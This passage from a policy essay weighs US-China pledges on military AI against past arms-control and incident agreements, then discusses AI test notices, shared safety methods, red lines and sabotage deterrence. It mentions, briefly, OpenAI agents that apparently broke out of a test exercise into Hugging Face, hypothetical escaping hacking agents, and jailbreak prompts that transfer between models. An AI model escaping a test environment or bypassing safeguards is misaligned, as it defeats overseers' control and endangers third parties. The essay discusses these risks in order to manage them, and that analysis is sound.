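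Other Chinese writers are wary. Georgetown researcher Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found military experts who worried that AI systems were unreliable and easy to deceive. The Party also has reasons to keep control over anything that can start a war. Some people in the Chinese system would therefore welcome a serious pledge, but outsiders cannot see whether their view is prevailing.

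The two countries' records on wider declarations do not suggest much enthusiasm for binding themselves. In February 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague. That December, the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. The United States also endorsed the 2024 Seoul document that China rejected. But after Trump returned to office, it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025. Neither country signed the declaration when the Seoul conference met again in Spain in February 2026.

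Nine months later, if Bessent is right, the two presidents privately accepted a principle close to ones their governments had declined to sign. They may prefer a deal between themselves to rules drafted by others. An unwritten principle is also easier to agree to than a written one.

### Whether an uncheckable pledge is worth having

Sceptics can fairly object that the pledges are vague, impossible to verify and mostly a repeat of existing policy. The lack of verification is the most serious objection. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer studied a recommendation or just clicked to approve it, and programmers could remove the approval step overnight. In the earlier example of a promise to warn, a state kept its word because its rival had some chance, *q*, of discovering a breach. For a human-control pledge in peacetime, *q* is close to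 zero.

A pledge to keep humans in control can last only where neither side wants to break it. The Lima statement probably meets that test, because no leader gains by giving up the choice to start a nuclear war. The Shenzhen pledge probably does not, at least for fast conventional battles at sea or in the air, where a military that lets its software act alone might win. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", and a commander who believes that will not want to be the slower side. Widening the pledge from nuclear use to all major actions therefore made it more important but much harder to keep.

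Supporters can answer that a pledge may influence a government's staff even if its rival never checks compliance. An officer who thinks a war plan leaves too much to software can object that the president has promised otherwise. An official buying a new command system can ask for a screen that shows the original images as well as the summary, and a senator can cite the pledge in support of a bill. These effects are plausible but depend on somebody passing the promise on. Neither country has announced an order, a budget request or a training exercise that puts the Shenzhen pledge into practice.

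The pledges may also help in later negotiations. Beijing refused the Seoul wording in September 2024 and accepted a narrower version two months later, so its position can change. American diplomats can now quote the Lima statement to Chinese colleagues who say that human control is too sensitive to discuss. But both governments could treat the general promise as an achievement and never get to the details, much as leaders still only repeat the nuclear sentence after more than 40 years.

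Sullivan said in Lima that the two governments could begin with basic principles and build from there. The easiest addition would be to extend the Lima promise from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the warnings and analysis behind it. The United States adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, so it would give up nothing new unless the Trump administration has changed the policy. China would have to consider how much AI it wants in the early-warning system it is now building, and a limit is easier to set before the system is finished.

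Defining "major" for conventional war would take longer, but the governments could start with a short list of actions, such as strikes on the other country's territory and attacks on its warning satellites. For each, they could say who has to approve the action and what that person must see first. Neither side could verify the other's answers, but each could run an exercise with false recommendations and ask its own officers whether they were able to reject them.

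## Rules of conduct and advance notice: how earlier narrow agreements fared

A government cannot check a rival's pledge to keep humans in control, but it can see a warship cut across the path of one of its ships or a missile leave its silo. Since 1972, several pairs of hostile governments have agreed on how to behave during such events or to give advance notice of them. Some of these agreements have survived wars, while others have made little difference.

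### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea. They steered straight at each other's ships to see who would turn away, flew low over each other's decks and practised attacks. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided twice with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea a year later while making close passes of the aircraft carrier Essex, killing its whole crew.

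The US or Soviet navy could have mistaken the next collision for an attack. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then did most of the negotiating in two short rounds. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Warner later supported the nuclear risk centres as a senator.

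The agreement covers the high seas and the air above them. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) sets out its main terms. Ships must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision" and must not get in the way of the other side's formations. Crews may not stage mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. Spy ships may watch only from a safe distance. Each side also generally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

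The negotiators left out some hard subjects. Moscow wanted a minimum distance between ships but dropped the demand when Washington refused, on the understanding that the two sides could return to it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The Americans also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Neither side had to give up any ships or stay out of any part of the high seas.

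The agreement also led to a shared code, which crews can send by flag, flashing light or radio. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction for American commanders, lists the signals. "RT9" followed by a 6 means that a ship will cross 600 metres behind the other. "PJ3" warns of a steering fault, so a sudden swerve looks less like an attempt to ram. A crew testing its guns sends "UY10", but still may not point them at the other ship. The reply "ZL3" means that the crew received a signal but did not understand it.

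When a crew thinks the other side has broken the rules, it reports at once, and the navy can raise the matter with the other country's naval attaché. Under the instruction, these conversations "are not diplomatic protests". A full written report follows within 15 working days, including when an American ship is accused. The instruction recommends video with part of the crew's own ship in the foreground, because close-ups taken for intelligence purposes do not show how near the ships were. Officers from the two navies then review the evidence at a yearly meeting.

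Within two years, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, who took the figures from an article by a retired American admiral. The figures are uncertain because they depend on which encounters somebody chose to count, and one tense month can change them considerably. In April 1980 the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days after it sent a ship to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Two more incidents that month brought the total to eight, a fifth of the 40 reported for a whole year.

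Other evidence suggests that the agreement helped. In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during a war between Israel and its neighbours, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement, but the navies kept using the agreement even when relations were terrible in the early 1980s. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff liked it enough to suggest something similar for land forces, which led to a second agreement in 1989 that also covers dangerous interference with the other side's command networks. Several NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, made their own agreements with Moscow about incidents at sea.

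The 1972 agreement did not prevent every collision. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were challenging a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through Soviet coastal waters, where the agreement did not apply. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989, when Moscow accepted that warships could pass without asking. By then the Soviet navy sailed worldwide, so it too had reason to want that freedom.

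Yearly meetings did not guarantee good behaviour either. The 2016 review took place in Naples in June, and two close encounters with American warships happened in the Mediterranean around that time, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). But the two sides still had somewhere to complain, and they met again in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

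### Similar rules between the United States and China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea, but they set no new rules. Both countries' navies were among the 21 Pacific navies that adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea in April 2014. That November, Washington and Beijing signed a memorandum on encounters between their own ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Much of this resembles the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, including the warning against aiming weapons at the other side. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the arrangements ambiguous and voluntary.

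These agreements have not prevented close encounters. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur near a reef that Beijing claims in the South China Sea. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing points instead to the number of American flights over the South China Sea, which a research group there puts at about 1,000 a year.

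After Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, American officials reported a sharp drop in risky intercepts, although the rules had not changed. That suggests Chinese pilots were following political instructions more than the memorandum. Pedrozo, a critic of China, concedes that a similar change followed the EP-3 collision of 2001, when Chinese air force pilots became much safer and more professional without any new rules.

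Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, gives two good reasons why a copy of the 1972 agreement would not suit these two countries. One is that such an agreement binds navies, while many of the ships that harass American vessels near China are not naval. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to brake. Only one of the three Chinese government vessels directing them belonged to the navy.

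His other explanation is that the two countries disagree about the law. China claims the right to forbid military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States says anyone may conduct it there. Rules for passing safely are of limited use if one side thinks the other should not be there. This disagreement explains the Decatur encounter better than the cargo ships do, because that encounter involved two warships, which the 2014 rules plainly covered.

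The Soviet Union was more like the United States in this respect. In 1970 it held a naval exercise with over 200 ships, and its fleet operated off both American coasts. Limits on where warships could go would have hurt both navies. Pedrozo thought China, too, might change its mind once its ships sailed further from home. They now do, and some have operated off Alaska, but Beijing still objects to American surveillance near its own coast.

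### Notice before a missile launch

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range missile from land or from a submarine, so that a test would not be mistaken for an attack. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. The nuclear risk centres send it, and it remains valid for four days in case of a delay.

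The agreement requires very little of governments, since they already have to warn ships and aircraft before testing a missile. The notice reveals nothing about the missile's design.

Russia and the United States have kept notifying each other of missile launches even when relations were very bad. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would still give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow said it had sent Washington an automatic warning half an hour earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice shortly before the launch. The 1988 agreement probably did not require this, because it covers only longer-range missiles. But Russia did not want the United States to misread the launch, and a channel for sending the warning already existed.

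It is harder to show that notices have prevented a disaster, because nobody can know which wars would have happened without them. The best evidence is an incident in January 1995, when Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile from a submarine. Russian officers activated the briefcase that lets the president order a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was, but the crews would have had no reason for alarm if they had received the message.

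China has no such agreement with the United States, though it has had one with Russia since 2009. On 25 September 2024, China fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the Pacific since 1980. It gave Washington some notice, which a Pentagon spokeswoman called a step in the right direction. Japan and Kiribati said they had received no warning of a missile test. So Beijing was willing to give notice of a long-range test that would alarm other countries, but it chose whom to tell and did not promise notice of future tests.

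### India, Pakistan and the January lists

In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it came into force in January 1991. Every 1 January, they exchange lists of the sites it covers.

India and Pakistan have exchanged the lists every year since 1992. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to the Indian news site Lokmat News, and it came less than eight months after four days of fighting between them. Diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad hand over the lists at the same time, so neither government has to go first.

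Neither India nor Pakistan publishes its list. In 1992 each reportedly left out an enrichment plant, so the lists may be incomplete. It is also unclear how much the agreement restrains either government. They have fought several times since 1991, and no one has shown that either deliberately attacked a nuclear plant. But each might well have held back without the agreement, because radiation could spread to its own territory and the other side could retaliate in kind.

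The fighting of May 2025 was an unusual test. After reports of a strike on Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, the Indian air force denied hitting it. About fifteen months later General Anil Chauhan, by then retired as head of India's armed forces, said an Indian weapon had hit the hills by accident, The Tribune reported in *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor* (2026). India had sent loitering munitions, which circle an area looking for a target, to find Pakistani radars around the city of Sargodha, 10 km from the hills. Such a weapon searches for about two hours, and if it finds nothing "it will come and hit somewhere", he said in Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026).

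The International Atomic Energy Agency found no radiation leak. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Kirana Hills was on them, and therefore whether India broke the agreement. The accident still exposes a weakness in any promise not to attack certain places. The officers who launched the weapon may have fully intended to keep that promise, but to be sure of keeping it, someone also had to program the weapon to avoid the listed sites or to crash harmlessly when it ran out of time.

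### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

American officials had long accused Chinese military hackers of stealing secrets to benefit Chinese companies. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, but they did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments.

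Beijing had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers, and by September his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told American executives that his measures would show this was more than "being mildly upset". Beijing had just sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

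The most detailed public figures come from the American security company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working in China's interests. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and the rest affected organizations in 25 other countries. FireEye counted more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A long break-in appears to count in every month it lasted, so shorter break-ins could explain part of the fall. FireEye also sees mostly its own customers' networks. But it sells protection from hackers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate a decline.

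In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Intrusions dropped again in the weeks before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. The promise therefore cannot have started the decline, but it could have prolonged it.

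American pressure better explains the start of the decline, which began around the time of the indictments. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also mentioned the embarrassment of a 2013 report exposing one Chinese military unit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. But Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption at the same time, and both efforts would have reduced hacking by officers who used military equipment to make money on the side. These causes cannot be separated by date, and they probably worked together.

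The hackers may also have become harder to detect. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* quotes Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, who thought China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. But for better hiding alone to explain a drop from 70 to 5, FireEye's chance of noticing an intrusion would have had to fall to a fourteenth of its earlier level, which is a large drop for two years. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hackers as stealthier and better coordinated, but it refers to roughly the five years before 2023. The fall by 2016 was therefore probably real, though smaller than the fall in FireEye's count.

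China's restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The US Trade Representative reported the same month that Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to be growing again. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working with their country's security ministry to steal business secrets, and said this violated the agreement. China denied the accusations. A trade war had begun that summer, so Beijing had less reason to think that restraint would spare it from American penalties.

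Proving a violation was also difficult. An investigator had to show both that a hacker worked for the state and that he wanted to help a company. FireEye found intruders looking at files on navigation software, which could help an aircraft manufacturer or an air force. Stealing the files for the air force would not break the promise.

### What the agreements that lasted have in common

| Agreement | Who could be hurt | Who handles it | How often they use it | Can the other side see a breach? | Record |
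|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Both navies | Naval officers | Signals at sea, yearly reviews | Usually | In use for at least 46 years |
| US-China rules at sea and in the air, 1998 and 2014 | Both, but mostly near China | Military officers | Yearly, with interruptions | Yes, but they disagree on what is a breach | Many close encounters |
| US-Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Both countries | Duty officers | Every long-range launch | Yes | Outlasted the Soviet Union |
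| India-Pakistan lists, 1988 | Both countries | Diplomats | Every January | An attack, but not a missing site | 35 exchanges in a row |
| Obama-Xi promise, 2015 | Mostly American companies | Police and security officials | Occasional meetings | Rarely | Broken within about three years, according to Washington |

The three agreements with the best records protect both sides from roughly the same danger, which seems to matter more than anything else in the table. The 2015 promise is a partial exception. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so the deal gave China little protection. China still seems to have held back for a while because it feared sanctions. A threat can replace shared danger, but only if someone keeps the threat credible.

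Contact between professional counterparts helps less than the US-Soviet success at sea suggests. American and Chinese officers have met for years under the 1998 arrangement, and they understand ships as well as the Soviets did, but they cannot settle their political leaders' disagreement about who may sail where. India and Pakistan have no joint body of nuclear engineers, yet their diplomats exchange the lists without difficulty. Experts seem most useful where a rule requires judgment, such as deciding whether a ship kept "well clear".

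An established routine is awkward to stop. If India withheld its list one January, everybody would notice and ask why. But Beijing still broke one when it suspended the maritime consultations in 2022. A government may find it easier to drop a meeting, which it can present as a favour to the other side, than a notice that also protects its own forces. China's missile notice of 2024 shows that a warning can be useful even without a routine.

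Detecting a breach helps only if both sides agree on what counts as one. The crew of the Impeccable filmed the ships that blocked it, but the video changed nothing because Beijing thought the Impeccable was the one breaking the law. The India-Pakistan lists have lasted even though neither country can easily tell whether the other has left a site out. An omission mainly hurts the country that makes it, because the hidden site loses the agreement's protection.

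Five cases are too few to prove much, and because all of them are well known, they may not be typical. The agreements that lasted also required little of governments, so they may have lasted mainly because no government had much to gain by leaving.

### Three possible rules for AI

Researchers have been trying to adapt these agreements to AI. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would do for drones what the 1972 agreement did for warships. They also proposed marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that narrower limits may be possible in specific cases.

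In 2023 Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results of a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, organized on confidence-building measures for AI. The participants discussed six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing descriptions of models, labelling AI-generated content, testing models together, and sharing data sets and evaluations. Companies have made the most progress on model descriptions, which the large American laboratories now publish with most major releases. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel, but there is no public sign that they have tested a model together.

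A government could warn its rival before one of its companies tests a powerful AI agent's ability to break into computers. The notice might give the dates of the test and list the internet addresses the agent's traffic would come from if it escaped. If engineers in Wuhan saw an intruder using one of those addresses, they would know whom to call, even if the laboratory had not yet noticed the escape. The three to five days' notice in the 1972 agreement would probably be enough.

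Laboratories run far too many tests to report them all, so the governments would need a threshold. A good one would cover any test of a new frontier model's hacking ability that is run without the model's usual safeguards, however well the laboratory thinks it has sealed the test. Covering only tests in which the agent has internet access would miss the accidents that matter most, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside their exercise.

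Both countries could suffer from such an accident, and the notices could become routine. Breaches are harder to detect than with missiles because satellites cannot see a test inside a data centre. A company could skip the notice and nobody abroad would know unless the agent escaped. But escapes are the cases the other side cares about, and the missing notice would then be obvious, so a company that skips it is relying on its safeguards to hold.

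A government could use notices, like false warnings, as cover for a deliberate break-in, so the rule would have to say that giving notice does not excuse the damage. The information would also have to reach the engineers at the power company or hospital, or it would be as useless as the Norwegian letter of 1995. Neither government has publicly proposed such notices. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a natural place to start, because the two sides must agree on which tests are risky before they can report them.

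A US-China ban on AI-run attacks on hospitals or power grids would resemble the India-Pakistan agreement. Both the US and China would benefit, since both depend on hospitals and electricity. In 2015 they accepted a voluntary UN norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

That norm has not inspired much confidence. In 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it. Cutting the power near a port or an air base could help greatly in a war over Taiwan, so either military would be reluctant to give up the option. Disabling a hospital would help much less, and the laws of war already protect hospitals, so a rule about hospitals alone would stand a better chance.

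The words "AI-run" would cause problems, because the victims of an attack can rarely tell whether a person or an AI agent directed it, and the harm to patients is the same either way. A government could break the rule and claim that a person was in charge, or argue that the rule permits attacks by people. It would be simpler to ban all such attacks and add a duty that applies only to AI, such as building agents to leave a network as soon as they find that it belongs to a hospital. Kirana Hills shows why the extra duty is necessary.

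India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear sites because there are few of them and each side probably knows about most of them already. China and the United States have many thousands of hospitals, and a list of their network addresses would help anybody who wanted to attack them. The two governments could instead agree on a digital marker that hospitals put on their own systems, like a red cross painted on a roof. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing such an emblem. Criminals could use it to find victims, so it would be safer to try it first on networks where an attack would do little harm.

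**Marking of autonomous craft.** A captain who meets an uncrewed boat may not know whether somebody is steering it remotely, or whether it will recognise his signals. If it swerves towards his ship, he has to guess whether it is attacking, avoiding another boat or malfunctioning. A light or radio signal meaning "no person is steering this vessel" would help him decide how much room to leave. The two navies could also agree that such craft must recognise and answer a few signals from the existing codes.

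This rule comes closest to the 1972 agreement. Other ships can see and film an unmarked boat, officers can review the evidence at a yearly meeting, and both navies are buying more uncrewed vessels that could run into each other's ships. The International Maritime Organization has been working on a code for autonomous merchant ships, which may make such signals familiar to civilian crews. But the code does not apply to warships, and no government seems to have taken up the broader agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. Horowitz later joined the Pentagon, where he worked on an American declaration about the responsible military use of AI. The declaration does not require any markings, and China is not among the nearly 60 governments that have endorsed it.

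The dispute over surveillance near China would extend to drones. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the ship that launched it, the Bowditch, was trying to recover it. Beijing said it wanted to prevent a danger to shipping, and returned the glider five days later. A clear marking might have removed that excuse, but it would also make such craft easier to find and take. Navies will therefore want to leave underwater drones out of any agreement, as the Americans did with submarines in 1972, and start with drones on the surface, where everyone can see them.

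## Sharing safety methods and checking limits on AI

Test notices and drone markings would not change AI models themselves. The United States and China could go further by helping each other make models safer or by agreeing to limit them. Both are harder than they sound, partly because safer models are often more useful.

Some safety methods also have commercial value, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. This made chatbots less likely to give dangerous advice, but it also made them much better at following instructions, and so easier to sell. A country that taught its rival the method before it was widely known would have given away a commercial advantage along with a safety technique.

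Checking a limit on AI involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons, because an inspector who sees enough to prove compliance may also learn how a laboratory's models work.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from leaving with one. Weapons scientists had a remedy called the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

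Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan so that Soviet officials could read about them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the United States could share basic designs because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

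Even this had a possible drawback. A commander who trusts the locks on his weapons can spread the weapons among more bases and keep them ready to fire, which may make them easier to use.

When China reportedly asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. By then engineers were building locks deep into the warheads, and officials feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American weapon design. Countries offered such help may also distrust it. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not provide the locks. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American equipment in their warheads might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

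The United States did share other safety methods with China in the 1990s, through exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. According to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, the Americans offered their knowledge of how to track nuclear material and monitor arms control. The programme was meant to keep Chinese weapons secure, but the Americans also learned about the depth and geology of China's test tunnels, which later helped them estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The exchanges ended around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

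In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the countries' rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

It was much safer for the United States to tell a rival that locks on warheads were worth having than to show it how to wire one into a modern warhead. Much of AI safety work can also be divided into general ideas that are safer to share and technical details that are riskier to share.

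### Which safety work gives away least

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety. Would it advance AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities? Would it help the rival more than oneself? Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid? And would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They apply these questions to four areas. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks as follows:

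| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
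| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest option because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a shared definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel also needs. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own products.

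Research on verification is safer than it sounds, because the two sides can develop a measuring device without using it on anything secret. American and Soviet scientists did this in 1988, when each side measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. They agreed on the checks in 1990, and the treaty then came into force.

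A rival could still hide a flaw in a device it helped design and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Shared computers are riskier because a cluster that can test a model's safety can also train a better model. But joint use makes secret training on the cluster easier to notice.

These ratings are judgements, and none of the 22 authors gave a Chinese institution as an affiliation. An official in Beijing might see more than minimal risk in working on verification with people who have written openly about monitoring Chinese chips. The ratings also hide large differences within each area. For instance, sharing a test for biased answers reveals almost nothing, but a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons may require knowledge that governments classify.

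### What testers could tell each other

Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices would fall under evaluations, one of the riskier subjects in the table, but the risk would depend largely on what the testers say.

Suppose American testers want to know whether a model can break into a power grid's control system. They could safely tell Chinese colleagues that they run such a test, how many hours they give the model, and what kind of result would make them delay a release. They could also describe an accident, such as somebody leaving a practice network connected to the internet, so that Chinese laboratories would check their own networks.

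They should not share their attack prompts, the inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on freely available models often also worked on commercial ones. A Chinese laboratory could use American prompts to repair its own model, but someone could also use them against American models that millions of people rely on.

The two sides also could not share a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anybody who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. But they could discuss how to guard weights, which would serve an aim Bessent mentioned in Beijing. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he wanted a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on general security standards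 while each keeps its actual defences secret.

The hardest material to classify is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who doesn't do this may call a dangerous model safe. But the same techniques improve the model for everybody. Researchers found in 2022 that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers now build this into some models. Testers who share their latest elicitation techniques may be sharing improvements that developers will soon build into their products.

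Test results can reveal too much as well. If an American laboratory reported that its model had broken into 38 of 40 practice networks, Beijing would learn how good American cyber tools are becoming. It would learn less from a report that the model had crossed an agreed danger level. The two sides might also use secure computing environments that let testers examine a model without either side seeing the other's data. Bucknall and colleagues describe early demonstrations of such environments.

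Chinese officials would have something to offer in return, because China has required providers of public chatbots to assess them for security since 2023, whereas American testing before release is still mostly voluntary. But the Chinese tests cover political content as well as other dangers. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. American testers would have little use for much of this testing, so the two sides would first have to work out which risks they both count as safety problems.

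The two countries are closer at the company level. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Both documents are public, so comparing them would be an easy way to start.

### Red lines, a slowdown and the threat of sabotage

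Many scientists and some company leaders want much more than an exchange of methods. Some want governments to ban a short list of uses or behaviours, like the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their suggestions included bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

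Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. The Trump administration rejects global control of AI, while Beijing wants a larger role for the United Nations and says AI must stay under human control. Neither has published a list of prohibited behaviours that it would let the other side check.

Others want the leading developers to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, proposed this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it moves, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI promised to match it. The order makes sense because evaluators inside American companies could help verify a slowdown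 before anyone asked Beijing to believe in it.

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying it would help China catch up, as Boston 25 News reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Bessent's dialogue with China includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). There is no public sign that Beijing has offered to slow down.

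*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of agreement. It argues that a state close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI would endanger its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and then use covert cyberattacks to spoil the training. If that failed, they could attack power stations or bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

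Their idea has a great advantage in that neither government has to trust the other or sign anything. But AI improves gradually, whereas a missile attack is unmistakable, and spies might not know when a laboratory was close to a decisive advance. A government that acted too early would start a conflict over an ordinary model, and if it waited too long, the attack would accomplish nothing. Sabotage may also only delay a rival's work. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

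The threat would also undermine the incident channel. If each side expected the other to attack its laboratories, a runaway agent in a Chinese data centre would look like the start of sabotage, and Beijing would have more reason to doubt an American warning that it was an accident. Neither government has shown any public sign of adopting this strategy, though neither would be likely to announce a covert one.

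### Ways to check a limit on training

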